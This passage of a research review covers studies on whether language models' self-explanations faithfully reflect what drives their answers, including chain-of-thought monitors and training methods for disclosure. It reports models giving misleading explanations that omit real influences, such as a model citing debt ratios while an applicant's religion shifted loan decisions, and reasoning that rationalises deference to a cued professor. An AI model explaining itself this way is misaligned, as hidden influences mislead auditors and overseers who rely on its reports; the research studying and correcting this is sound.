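| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

(Because of rounding, some differences don't match the other columns exactly.)

In every family, a model's own explanations had a higher NSG than the other model's, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. The researchers take this as evidence of privileged access. Some of the advantage could come from the model reading its own chain of thought, which the other model never saw. But the Gemma models, which don't write a chain of thought before answering, also had an advantage, although it was the smallest.

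One example shows why a model's own explanation can predict its behavior better than another model's. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave her job. GPT-5.2 put most weight on her short time at the company, and Sonnet on her low pay for someone of her age and education. When the employee was changed to one who had been there longer and had a postgraduate degree, GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay, while Sonnet still predicted that she would leave. All five simulators predicted each model's new answer correctly from its own explanation and incorrectly from the other model's.

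However, the effect is small. With a starting accuracy of around 72%, these differences in NSG points amount to roughly 0.5 to 1.2 percentage points of accuracy, or 5 to 12 more correct predictions in a thousand. Between 88% and 95% of the benefit remained when a different model wrote the explanation. Most of what helps the simulators is therefore information that any capable model could supply, such as why a patient with these symptoms is probably healthy.

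The self-explanations also faced an easier comparison than "privileged access" suggests, because the other model was explaining its own answer, not trying to work out how the first model thinks. An outsider who had studied a few hundred of GPT-5.2's decisions might have noticed the weight it gives to time at the company and written an equally good explanation. The experiment does show that explanations contain information specific to the model that wrote them, but it does not settle whether the model gets this information by anything like introspection.

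### Whether people benefit

These experiments use language models as simulators, although the auditor is a person. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth tested both language models and people as simulators. They took yes-or-no questions that require some general knowledge and changed them in seven ways, such as replacing a word with a near-synonym or adding a relevant fact. The simulators then predicted a model's answer to the changed question.

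The explanations raised the accuracy of both language-model simulators, by about 30 percentage points on average for the weaker one and about 15 for the stronger. The larger study also found that stronger simulators gained less. It made little difference whether the model wrote its explanation before or after answering.

Hong and Roth then gave 28 volunteers a subset of the questions, with explanations from GPT-4. The volunteers' accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose from 3.21 to 4.38. Accuracy rose most when the changed question added a relevant fact (from 76% to 82%), and little or not at all when a language model had written the new question.

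This combination is worrying because people who become much more confident without becoming much more accurate are worse judges of when to trust the model. The study was small, and some of the extra confidence may have come from seeing the same question a second time. Still, Hong and Roth's summary that explanations help both people and language models overstates the human result, since a two-point gain in a study this small could easily be noise.

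The volunteers' written comments suggest that explanations help when they state a general criterion that also applies to the new question, but not when the new question changes a condition they don't discuss. Sometimes a persuasive detail led volunteers away from a correct guess. For example, one explanation compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer wrongly inferred that the model would call police officers' work dangerous.

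Language models are also poor substitutes for people here, since the simulator and the volunteers made the same yes-or-no prediction only about 60% of the time. NSG may well measure how much information an explanation contains, but a high score doesn't mean that people can extract it.

### Influences that explanations leave out

An explanation can have a good NSG and still omit something important. If an applicant's religion changes 4% of a model's loan decisions, a simulator without this information can still predict 96% of the decisions correctly. Researchers have to look for such an influence specifically to find it.

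*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin et al., 2026) automated the search. A language model reads a few dozen applications and suggests features that might affect the decision. It then writes two versions of each application, one with the feature and one without it or with its opposite. The model under test decides on both, and a statistical test determines whether the feature shifts its decisions in one direction. A feature counts as an unverbalized bias if it shifts decisions in this way and the model cites it in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed. "Bias" here means a systematic effect, whether or not it is unfair.

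They tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions, and found biases of this kind in all seven. Most were between 2 and 6 percentage points. Every gender bias they detected favored women, and every racial or ethnic bias favored applicants associated with a minority group. Some models also favored loan applications written in a more formal style.

In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 considered two loan applications that were identical except for a sentence about the applicant's religion. It rejected one, citing the ratio of debt to income, and approved the other, explaining that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Someone who read only one of these explanations would have no reason to suspect that religion had affected the decision. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited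 religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed.

These results need not contradict the NSG results, because explanations can convey the main reasons for most decisions and still leave out smaller influences that matter a great deal to the people affected. They are harder to reconcile with the idea that reasoning models are more open about what influences their decisions. On the loan task, Arcuschin and colleagues found the same number of unverbalized biases in the reasoning model QwQ-32B as in an ordinary model of the same size from the same developer.

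As a check, the researchers gave a model secret instructions to favor or disfavor certain features. The search found 34 of the 40 planted biases and always got the direction right. However, it can't find a bias that nobody suggests. The edited applications may also differ in more than the intended feature, and the researchers discarded 42% of the suggested features because of this.

The method also counts mentioning a feature as admitting its influence, even when the model dismisses the feature as irrelevant. Grok 4.1 Fast had few unverbalized biases, partly because it commented on applicants' backgrounds far more often than the other models. It mentioned one race-related feature in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. But in loan decisions, Grok typically noted the applicant's heritage and then dismissed it as irrelevant. If the heritage did affect the decision,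 that explanation would be false, but the method would not count the bias as unverbalized.

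## Teaching self-explanation from examples

Developers usually teach a language model a new kind of answer by supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the desired output. But nobody can write examples of faithful explanations, as Jacovi and Goldberg pointed out. Taking them from a language model doesn't help either, because another model's explanations would only be guesses about how the first one reached its answer, and the first model's own explanations are what the developer wants to fix.

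Researchers have tried three substitutes for explanations known to be correct. They can find the word that most affects the model's answer and write the explanation around it. They can train specific preferences into the model, so that they know the right answer when they ask the model about those preferences. Or they can take the answers from tools that measure what happens inside the model.

### Explanations built from an erasure test

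Doi and colleagues take the first route. One of their examples is the sentence "I hate waking up early", which the model labels negative. They run an erasure test on one word at a time and record how much less probable the model's answer becomes:

$$I(w\mid x)=p(\hat y\mid x)-p(\hat y\mid x_{-w})$$

Here $x$ is the text, $\hat y$ is the model's answer and $x_{-w}$ is the text with the word $w$ redacted. The researchers take the word that causes the largest drop, in this case "hate", and turn it into a training example in one of the three styles that the self-consistency check covers:

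- a word list ("hate");
- a redacted sentence ("I REDACTED waking up early");
- a counterfactual ("I love waking up early"), for which the model itself fills the gap with a word that should produce its second most likely answer.

The researchers trained two chat models based on Llama 2, Tulu-2 7B and 13B, on 50,000 of these explanations at a time. They mixed in 10,000 examples from the models' earlier training so that the models wouldn't forget other skills. The tasks were classifying the sentiment of tweets, judging entailment and identifying the topic of news stories. The researchers scored explanations with the self-consistency check, but counted any change of answer as a pass.

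Even the constructed explanations usually fail this test. For the 7B model on tweets, 34.2% of the constructed word lists passed, compared with 12.4% of the model's own lists before training and 30.0% after. One-word lists could not have scored much higher than 34%, because when there are only two labels, the word that lowers the probability most will change the answer if any single word can.

These are the pass rates for the 13B model before and after training:

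| Style | Tweets | Entailment | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 14.0% → 25.5% | 17.7% → 29.9% | 18.5% → 28.1% |
| Redaction | 11.0% → 20.4% | 31.7% → 30.6% | 14.9% → 26.5% |
| Counterfactual | 30.3% → 59.5% | 24.3% → 19.2% | 4.9% → 41.7% |

Across both models, scores rose in 15 of 18 combinations of style and task. As a control, Doi and colleagues trained the models on the correct classifications instead of explanations, and scores mostly stayed flat or fell.

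The training also changed the models' classification accuracy. After training on word lists, the 13B model's accuracy fell from 81.5% to 59.7% on news topics and from 81.4% to 65.3% on entailment. Doi and colleagues say that they saw no significant drop, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. The drop also matters for faithfulness, because a model with less confident answers may change them more easily when a word is removed. Lower accuracy can't explain all of the gains in faithfulness, though, since accuracy on tweets went up.

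Training on word lists generalized best. With no limit on list length, the 13B model's pass rate on tweets rose from 23.4% to 43.5%, and it also improved at every fixed length from one to five words. Training on tweets also raised its word-list scores by 7.2 points on entailment and 4.4 points on news topics. Redaction and counterfactual training didn't transfer reliably to other tasks. A model trained only to list words also got better at redacting and rewriting tweets, although a few of the comparisons between explanation styles use fewer than 50 explanations.

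Doi and colleagues considered whether the models had just learned a trick. The model trained on tweets named words like "hate" and "love" for tweets but "Iraq" and "Google" for news stories, and they took this as a sign of a more general ability. This is weak evidence, because any competent reader would expect those words to matter. A model could produce such explanations by naming the word most typical of its label. Hsia and colleagues constructed highlights this way, knowing only the classifier's answer.

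### Preferences that nobody could guess

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, avoid this problem by giving the model reasons that common sense can't supply. They invented 100 agents who each make one kind of purchase or choice. Macbeth, for example, is shopping for a condo. Each option has five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and each agent has a random weight between −100 and +100 for every attribute. The agent picks the option with the higher total

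$$\sum_{i=1}^{5}\omega_i o_i,$$

where $\omega_i$ is the weight of attribute $i$ and $o_i$ is the option's value on it, adjusted to a common scale.

Suppose Macbeth is choosing between two condos that differ only in ceiling height, which he weights at −80, and floor area, which he weights at +30. A condo that scores 0.9 on both gets −45, while one that scores 0.2 on height and 0.3 on area gets −7, so he buys the smaller one with lower ceilings. The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 such choices per agent, without including the weights in the examples.

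They then had each model make 50 new choices per agent and used these to estimate the weights it was using. The estimated weights correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the models had mostly learned the intended preferences. In separate sessions, the researchers asked each model how heavily it was weighting each attribute, without letting it make a choice first, so it couldn't infer the weights from its own decisions.

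Finally, they fine-tuned the models on one correct report for each of 50 agents and tested them on the other 50. They then swapped the halves and repeated the process. The table shows the correlation between the weights the models reported and the weights that guided their choices.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, guessing the new preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning the preferences from choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
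| After also training on correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Preferences never trained in, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Preferences never trained in, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

For the trained-in preferences, the share of the variation that the reports account for (the square of the correlation) rose from between 25% and 29% to about 55%. Plunkett and colleagues note that the best comparable result for people is a correlation of about 0.80.

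The models can't have learned what the other agents wanted from fifty reports about different agents. They must already have had this information after learning the choices, and the extra training presumably taught them how to express it. This would also explain why so few examples were enough, when Doi and colleagues used 50,000.

The last two rows of the table matter most for practical use because they concern preferences the models already had. Plunkett and colleagues asked the models about 100 new agents, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal, and the reports became much more accurate here too. But these preferences come from the model's general beliefs about what such a character would like, and another model might share those beliefs. The researchers didn't check whether another model could have guessed the weights, so the result shows that the reports are accurate, but not that they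 depend on anything special about the model's view of itself.

They also acknowledge that the models, while learning to make the choices, may have learned a matching description of themselves that they repeat when asked. *Can LLMs Introspect?* raises the same possibility. A stored description is fine for an auditor who wants to know how a model weighs income against debt, as long as it stays correct.

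### Labels from inside the model

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, by Li, Guo and colleagues, uses interpretability tools to produce its training labels. The researchers measured something in a model, wrote the result as a sentence and trained a copy of the model to produce that sentence. They trained separate explainers for three kinds of question.

**What does this internal feature represent?** At each layer, a language model represents every word or part of a word as a long list of numbers. Researchers can break these lists into features, which are patterns that occur with a recognizable kind of text. A feature active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris" might represent city names. The training labels came from Neuronpedia, a public database with feature descriptions that language models wrote after examining the texts that activate each feature. To ask about a feature,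 the researchers insert its pattern of numbers into the question where a word would normally go.

**What would happen if we changed this internal state?** Researchers give the target model the prompt "Paris is the capital of" and replace part of its internal state with the corresponding part from "Rome is the capital of", a technique called activation patching. The answer may stay "France" or change to "Italy", depending on the layer and word where they make the swap. The explainer has to predict whether the answer would change, and to what.

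**What would happen without this part of the input?** The researchers add a hint such as "The answer is B" to a multiple-choice question, and the explainer has to say how the target model's answer would change without the hint. The researchers can create these labels without access to the model's internals by running the question with and without the hint.

The next table shows how well Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B did when trained to explain themselves or each other. For features, a language model rated how closely the description matches the label, out of 100. For the other questions, the score is the percentage of completely correct answers.

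| Question | Model being explained | Trained on itself | Other model, trained on it | Itself, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features | Llama | 76.2 | 70.3 | 40.1 |
| Patching | Qwen | 64.0 | 54.1 | 5.0 |
| Patching | Llama | 48.6 | 41.7 | 3.2 |
| Hints | Qwen | 83.4 | 58.1 | 8.9 |
| Hints | Llama | 63.8 | 56.7 | 8.1 |

Training made a large difference. Before training, Qwen predicted that its answer would change without the hint on only 8.6% of the questions, although the researchers had chosen them so that it would change on about half.

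On the patching task, the Qwen explainer got 64.0% right when the question included the inserted internal state and 59.9% right when the researchers left it out. Most of its success must come from the sentence and the location of the swap, and only a little from reading the internal state.

The feature labels are also sometimes wrong. Li and colleagues examined 100 of the trained explainer's descriptions that had received the lowest possible rating. They attributed about 27 of the low ratings to errors by the explainer and over 40 to errors in the database's own descriptions. For example, the database describes one feature as representing computational terms, but the feature is active on phrases like "rather than". The trained explainer correctly described it as marking comparisons and contrasts.

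A model can learn to give better explanations than the ones it was trained on. On average, the trained Llama's descriptions predicted where features would be active slightly better than the database's descriptions did (a correlation of 0.45 against 0.43). The same may be true of the counterfactuals of Doi and colleagues. For the 13B model on tweets, 43.5% of the constructed counterfactuals passed, compared with 59.5% of the trained model's, though the second figure excludes explanations that broke the one-word limit.

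### Does a model explain itself better than an outsider?

In the table above, a model always explains itself better than the other model explains it. Li and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged access. The test goes back to *Looking Inward* (2024), in which Binder, Chua and colleagues trained models to answer questions about their own hypothetical outputs. For example, a model might be asked what the second letter of its response would be if it had to continue "Near the summits of Mount". If the model would write "Fuji", the correct answer is "u". Labels of this kind are very easy to get, because researchers can run the model and check its output.

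Binder and colleagues trained one model on 30,000 facts about itself and a second model on the same number of facts about the first. On new questions, the first model predicted itself more accurately than the second did, even when the second was more capable. This suggests that the facts alone don't explain the first model's accuracy. Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the stronger model, predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. More training data didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama leveled off at about 35%.

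In another experiment, they took the GPT-4o model that had learned to predict its own behavior and changed that behavior by training the model on responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without giving it any new facts about itself. On questions where its behavior had changed, its predictions matched the new behavior 35.4% of the time and the old behavior 21.7% of the time.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the model starts to compute its response internally and then extracts the property it was asked about. This fits their finding that models couldn't predict the sentiment of a film review they would write or the name of a main character in a story, since it is hard to see how a model could compute a whole review before producing a word. This mechanism would also make the skill less useful, because anyone who wants to know the second letter of a model's response can just ask for the response.

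Having similar representations helps a model describe another model's features, so a model's advantage in describing its own features can extend to closely related models. In the feature experiment, Llama 3 8B, an earlier release, described Llama 3.1's features as well as Llama 3.1 did (77.0 against 76.2), and the two models have very similar internal representations. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored 63.9 at first, but 74.1 when the researchers first trained a translation between its representations and the smaller model's. The instruction-tuned version of Google's Gemma 2 9B described the base model's features better than the base model did (57.1 against 43.5). *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Hu and Mahowald, 2025) compares models in a way designed to control for this kind of similarity.

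The results on hints conflict. Li and colleagues found a large advantage for self-explanation, but Binder and colleagues had found none. In Binder and colleagues' test of whether Llama 70B would give in to hints or to follow-ups like "Are you sure?", Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o, trained on the same facts, 76.5%. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes this conflict and also reports a negative result. It trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B on true-or-false claims about themselves or each other, and the other model did just as well as the model the claims were about. Li and colleagues had found a gap of 25 points with essentially the same two models. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, also found no consistent advantage for a model's own reports.

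The difference may come from the questions. In the hint experiment of Li and colleagues, the explainer must name the letter the model would choose without the hint, and the obvious way to do so is to answer the question again. Qwen would then get Qwen's own answer, while Llama would often get a different one. A yes-or-no question about whether some change would alter the model's behavior offers less opportunity for this. If this is right, the advantage of self-explanation should be largest when a model can answer by rerunning a short task, which most of an auditor's questions don't allow.

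### When the labels go out of date

Fine-tuning changes a model, so labels that described it before training may be wrong afterward. Li and colleagues avoid this by keeping the original model fixed and training a copy to explain it. But a user who talks to the trained copy will expect it to explain its own answers.

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, tested which version a trained model describes. They asked Qwen3 8B how its answers would change without a hint or a piece of framing, and trained it on labels taken from the original model. To limit the drift in its behavior, they added a second term to the training objective:

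$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E_{(q,e)}\big[-\log p_{M}(e\mid q)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb E_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{M_0}(y\mid x)\,\|\,p_{M}(y\mid x)\big)\big]$$

The first term rewards the model $M$ for giving the labeled explanation $e$ in response to the question $q$. The second penalizes $M$ for answering ordinary inputs $x$ differently from the original model $M_0$. It uses KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions. The weight $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty.

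Suppose the original model answered A with the hint and B without it, so the training label is "removing the hint changes the answer." After training, the model answers B with or without the hint. If it has only memorized the pattern of the labels, it will still say that removing the hint changes the answer, which is now false.

When the model's old and new behavior called for different explanations, the trained model's explanations matched its new behavior 79% of the time on hints, 82% on judgments of people's conduct in Reddit stories and 63% on whether to refuse a request. Without the penalty, the model's behavior changed more, and its explanations matched its original behavior better than its new behavior.

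This suggests that developers who train on examples don't have to recompute every label as the model changes. Labels from a different but similar model also worked. Guo and colleagues think the effect depends on the labels staying close to the model's current behavior throughout training, but their experiment with different learning rates counts against this explanation.

### What the labels guarantee and how far the skill carries

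| Source of labels | What is certain | What is missing | Where the skill transferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure test (Doi and colleagues) | Redacting this word lowers the answer's probability more than redacting any other single word | Effects that need several words together | Longer word lists; to a small extent, other tasks; some other styles |
| Trained-in preferences (Plunkett and colleagues) | The weights behind the choices used in training | How completely the model adopted them | Preferences that the model already had |
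| Interpretability tools (Li and colleagues) | The measured outcome of a swap or of removing a hint, though not the feature descriptions | An account of a whole decision | From features to complete internal states |

The labels used by Plunkett and colleagues come closest to what an auditor wants, because they show how much each consideration counted. But researchers can produce these labels only for preferences they have trained into a model. A lender would not retrain its model on random preferences before an audit, so the approach is useful only if the skill carries over to the model's existing preferences. The rise from about 0.4 to 0.7 is therefore the most encouraging result in these three studies, although it covers only choices between two options with five attributes, and the study did not include a comparison with an outsider.

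The other two sources work on a model as it is. Their labels are narrower, and the transfer is weaker or less tested. Li and colleagues found the same pattern for all three kinds of question, but they trained a new explainer for each, so they didn't show that learning to answer one kind helps with another. Binder and colleagues tested for broader transfer, and their trained models improved on one test of self-knowledge that resembled the training tasks but didn't consistently improve on the others.

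All of these labels also have a rigid form, such as a word, five numbers or a fixed sentence with a blank to fill in. Fine-tuning on examples requires a text for the model to imitate, and nobody has a way to derive a faithful paragraph of prose from a measurement. A faithful chain of thought is even harder to produce. As Doi and colleagues point out, each step has to influence the later steps as well as the answer, so a researcher can't write one after the fact.

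## Rewarding self-explanations that match behavior

Researchers can have the model write explanations and then score them, instead of writing faithful explanations themselves. An explanation of one answer usually implies something about the model's other answers. If a chatbot explains that it chose option B because a professor recommended B, it should be less likely to choose B when the prompt doesn't mention the professor. Researchers can run the prompt without the professor and reward the explanation if the result fits. They don't need to know the correct explanation to do this, because they only have to observe what the model does, as often as they like.

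Hase and Potts, Cheah and colleagues, and *Self-CTRL* all train models this way. Training could raise the reward by changing either the explanation or the behavior, and the projects handle this differently.

### How Counterfactual Simulation Training works

The method of Hase and Potts has five steps. The last four repeat for up to six rounds so that the training examples stay current as the model changes.

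1. Pair each question with a changed version of it. In the experiments with cues, the original question contains a cue such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", and the changed version leaves the cue out. In the other experiments, a language model writes a related question, for instance by asking about the least of something instead of the most.
2. Run the model on both questions and record its chains of thought and answers.
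3. Have a simulator predict the answer to the changed question, once from the model's original answer and chain of thought, and once from the original answer alone.
4. If the chain of thought led to a wrong prediction, have an untrained copy of the model rewrite it, up to ten times, until the simulator predicts correctly.
5. Train the model to imitate the chains of thought that led to correct predictions and to avoid the ones that didn't.

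The two predictions in step 3 determine the reward, which sets how heavily each example counts in step 5.

| Prediction with the chain of thought | Prediction from the answer alone | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 5 |
| Right | Right | 1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −1 |
| Wrong | Right | −5 |

Suppose the model answers B when the prompt includes the professor's opinion and A when it doesn't. A simulator that sees only the answer B will usually predict B for the prompt without the opinion, which is wrong. If the chain of thought includes "I would choose A, but I will defer to the professor", the simulator can predict A, and the reward is 5. If the chain of thought only gives arguments for B, the reward is −1. Suppose instead that the model would have answered B even without the opinion. The simulator's prediction from the answer alone is then right, and a chain of thought that falsely claims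 deference would make the prediction wrong, for a reward of −5.

For each question, training minimizes

$$L=-R^{+}\log p_\theta(r^{+},y^{+}\mid x)\;-\;\lambda\,|R^{-}|\,\log\big(1-p_\theta(r^{-},y^{-}\mid x)+\epsilon\big)$$

where

- $x$ is the original question;
- $r^{+}$ and $y^{+}$ are a chain of thought and answer to imitate, and $r^{-}$ and $y^{-}$ are a chain of thought and answer to avoid;
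- $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model, with weights $\theta$, gives to that text;
- $R^{+}$ and $R^{-}$ are the rewards from the table;
- $\lambda$, set to 0.4, controls how much the examples to avoid count;
- $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that keeps the logarithm finite.

(The paper writes the same $R$ in both terms, but the second term discourages bad reasoning only if $R$ there means the size of the reward without its minus sign.)

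The first term is ordinary fine-tuning, except that an example with a reward of 5 counts five times as much as one with a reward of 1. Training on all the good chains of thought with equal weight and no examples to avoid worked less well. Hase and Potts saw little difference between $\lambda$ values of 0.1, 0.4 and 1, so the unequal weights probably matter more than the penalty.

The method is meant to be neutral about whether a model should defer to professors, as long as it discloses doing so. But the highest reward is mostly available when the model has followed a cue, so training also encourages it to follow cues. The reward of 5 is a compromise. Hase and Potts found that it kept large models' susceptibility to cues roughly constant, while a higher reward could increase it and a lower one could reduce it. To keep the model's other answers stable, they added many of the changed questions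 to the training data, paired with the answers the model had already given.

Step 4 distinguishes the method from ordinary reinforcement learning. When a cue has changed the answer, the instructions tell the rewriting model to begin with its own reasoning from the version without the cue, then state that it is changing its answer because of the cue, and end with the cued answer. In the experiments with cues, perhaps 80% of chains of thought pass the simulator's test at the start, and rewriting fixes 90% of the rest, so 98% of the questions have an example to imitate.

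One of the questions is about a man who sets fire to a trash container in a restaurant's restroom so that he can escape without paying. The choices are that he is guilty of arson because he meant to commit an unlawful act (A) or because he was reckless about the building (B). When the prompt includes the claim that Robert Sapolsky, a Stanford professor, thinks the answer is B, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights switches from A to B. Before training, its chain of thought mentions that Sapolsky is a neuroscientist, gives legal reasons for B and adds that his view probably reflects an understanding of the law. After training, it gives reasons for A and then states that the model will defer to Sapolsky. A test that checks only whether the chain of thought mentions Sapolsky might have passed the first version too, even though that version misleads readers about what the model would have answered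 without him.

### What the training achieves with cues

The gains are clearest when the simulator serves as a monitor, which uses a chain of thought to detect whether a cue changed the answer. On SNLI, a set of entailment questions, training raised the monitor's recall, the share of cue-changed answers it caught, from 12% to 87%. False alarms stayed below 3%, so the model did not simply learn to attribute every answer to a cue. The monitor's accuracy without the chain of thought barely changed, so the improvement came from the reasoning and not from a change in the answers.

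Hase and Potts summarize most of their results with a score called G-mean, which is high only if a monitor both catches the influenced answers and avoids false alarms. It rose by 31 to 48 points across their main experiments with cues. They trained the models on six cues and kept six others for testing, and the models became more open about those too. The improvement also carried over to new subjects. Training gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, only on cued questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test, raised its G-mean from 0.55 to 0.90 on school science and from 0.25 to 0.72 on medical board exams.

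Larger models were no better before training but gained more from it. On unfamiliar cues, Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 235 billion weights both started at 35%, and training raised the smaller model to 61% and the larger to 70%. The trend may be weaker than it appears, because the 235-billion model did not clearly beat one with 30 billion.

Hase and Potts also tested whether prompting could match training, using four prompts on the largest Qwen model. One gave Jacovi and Goldberg's definition of faithfulness and told the model not to leave out anything that had affected its answer. The most effective prompt described the test: a simulator would read the reasoning and predict the answer to a changed question. It raised G-mean by 11.1 points, compared with 35.9 for training. For gpt-oss-120b, whose reasoning style hardly responds to instructions, they increased the reasoning effort instead,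 which made little difference.

Although training did much better, the 11 points suggest that an untrained model can already detect, to some extent, whether a cue decided its answer, but usually doesn't mention it. Plunkett and colleagues' results also suggest this, since fifty examples were enough to improve a model's reports about preferences it had already learned.

Reinforcement learning alone also did worse than the full method. In this comparison, the model wrote eight chains of thought per question and was trained with the same rewards, but bad chains were not rewritten. G-mean on unfamiliar cues leveled off at around 67%, compared with 81% with rewriting. Hase and Potts gave reinforcement learning the simulator that suited it best, so the comparison isn't biased against it.

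A likely reason is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already does occasionally. If a model admits to following a professor in 2% of its responses, eight attempts at a question will include an admission only about 15% of the time, and the other questions provide no admission to reinforce. The rewriting step supplies one almost every time. Reinforcement learning also lengthened the average chain of thought from 137 to 187 words, whereas rewriting left it at 133. Longer reasoning presumably mentioned the cue more often by chance, so training favored longer responses.

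The closest earlier method is verbalization fine-tuning, which Turpin and colleagues proposed in 2025. It also rewrites chains of thought and trains on the results, but it selects them differently. A language model judges whether each chain of thought acknowledges the cue and uses it to reach the answer. If the cue influenced the answer and the chain of thought doesn't say so, a language model is prompted to add the admission. When Hase and Potts ran both methods on gpt-oss-120b, theirs had higher recall and fewer false alarms on both familiar and unfamiliar cues. The lower false-alarm rate makes sense because their rewards explicitly penalize claiming an influence that wasn't there. The comparison may have favored their method, since they ran it themselves and measured the results with the kind of simulator their method trains against.

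### Where it stops working

The gains are smaller when the changed question isn't just the original with a cue removed. In these experiments, a language model wrote the changed questions, and the researchers kept only those for which the model being explained and the simulator disagreed about the correct answer. The simulator can't do well on these by answering them itself, so it has to rely on the model's reasoning.

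In one example, the model has to determine whether "A man with a backpack looks upon white objects on the ground" implies that the man is hiking. It answers no, and still answers no when a changed version puts him on a mountain trail. Before training, its reasoning for the first answer was that he might be on a street, so the simulator wrongly predicted that the mountain trail would change the answer. After training, its reasoning was that he could just be standing there, which is equally possible on a mountain trail, and the simulator predicted correctly.

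On SNLI, training raised the simulator's accuracy on such questions by about 2 percentage points. Only part of this gain came from better reasoning. The contribution of the chain of thought (the simulator's accuracy with it minus its accuracy without it) rose from 1.5 to 2.4 points, but the model's answers also became easier to predict from one another. On a set of questions about justice, the contribution rose from 1.5 to 3 points. On two other sets, about everyday ethics and law, the whole improvement came from more predictable answers, and on MMLU there was no improvement.

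Another experiment may explain the difference. The researchers put the cue in the changed question instead of the original one, so the model had to describe how a cue would affect it before seeing the cue. The trained model picked a cue more or less at random. For example, it might explain that it would ignore a note marking the correct answer, even though the changed question contained a professor's opinion. When the professor's opinion is in the original prompt, it is a clue to what the explanation should cover. But if the original question is about a man with a backpack, nothing indicates whether the next question will move him to a mountain or take away the backpack, and the explanation can't cover every possible change.

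This limits how far the 87% applies to the auditor from earlier sections. Usually, neither she nor the model can identify which feature of a loan application to worry about. Unlike most influences, cues are also conspicuous and have no legitimate bearing on the question.

Training helped much less with cues that argue against an option. Hase and Potts tried four of these, such as a programmer's comment marking an option as incorrect and not to be shown to a language model. They changed the largest Qwen model's answers 18% of the time, nearly as often as cues that argue for an option (22%). Training raised G-mean from 34% to 72% for cues arguing for an option, but only from 53% to 57% for cues arguing against one. The model had reached perfect scores on its training questions, and the test used the same four cues with new questions, so it had evidently memorized its training examples without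 learning a general habit. Hase and Potts suspect that the cause is language models' trouble with negation, though they don't test this.

Training on cues also didn't help with the generic questions, or vice versa, so the researchers had to train a separate model for each. A model that had learned to identify what determined its answer should do better at both, so the lack of transfer suggests that the models learned something narrower. Hase and Potts conclude that faithfulness training may need a wide variety of data.

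### Mentioning a factor only when it mattered

Cheah and colleagues use a simpler reward that doesn't need a simulator. They change a question by inserting something into it, and compare two yes-or-no facts. *Influence*, $I$, is 1 if the insertion changed the model's answer and 0 if it didn't. *Mention*, $M$, is 1 if the explanation contains the insertion and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is

$$r=\mathbf 1\{M=I\},$$

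which is 1 when the two agree and 0 otherwise. The model therefore earns the reward by mentioning an insertion that mattered or by leaving out one that didn't.

The insertions are either single words or opinions in favor of a wrong answer, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A." For the single words, a program adds a word wherever the grammar allows, and a language model picks the most natural-sounding result. For example, a question might ask why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and the model might answer that Jordan wanted to be helpful. If inserting "secretly" before "stayed late" changes the model's answer to say that Jordan wanted to take credit, then $I$ is 1 and the explanation should mention "secretly".

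The model gives its answer first. In a new session, it receives the changed question together with that answer and writes 16 explanations. Training then compares each explanation's reward with the group's average. If four of the 16 mention "secretly", the average reward is 0.25. Those four score well above it and become more likely, while the other twelve become slightly less likely. The training signal applies only to the text of the explanation, so it doesn't directly reward the model for changing its answers. If all 16 explanations mention the word, or none do, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that question.

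To evaluate the result over a whole dataset, Cheah and colleagues use Phi-CCT, a score from Siegel and colleagues (2025). It is the correlation between influence and mention. For two yes-or-no quantities, this is

$$\phi=\frac{ad-bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

where $a$ counts influential insertions that the explanation mentions, $b$ influential ones that it leaves out, $c$ mentions of insertions that had no influence, and $d$ correct silences. Suppose a model explains 100 answers. It mentions 40 influential insertions and misses 10, and it mentions 5 that had no influence and is correctly silent about 45. Then

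$$\phi=\frac{40\times45-10\times5}{\sqrt{50\times50\times45\times55}}=\frac{1750}{2487}\approx0.70.$$

An ordinary cue test would count only the 50 influential insertions and give this model 80%. It would give 100% to a model that mentions every insertion, whether or not it had an effect. Phi-CCT gives such a model zero, because its mentions don't indicate which insertions were influential. Cheah and colleagues built a similar safeguard into the training reward by balancing their data so that half the insertions were influential. A model that always mentions the insertion, or never does, is therefore rewarded only half the time.

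### Detecting an influence without disclosing it

Before using reinforcement learning, Cheah and colleagues tried fine-tuning on labeled examples. They told the model about an insertion and trained it to answer "Yes" or "No" when asked whether the insertion had changed its decision. On test questions, the correlation between Qwen3 8B's answers and the truth rose from 0.24 to 0.55 for inserted random words and from −0.05 to 0.59 for inserted opinions.

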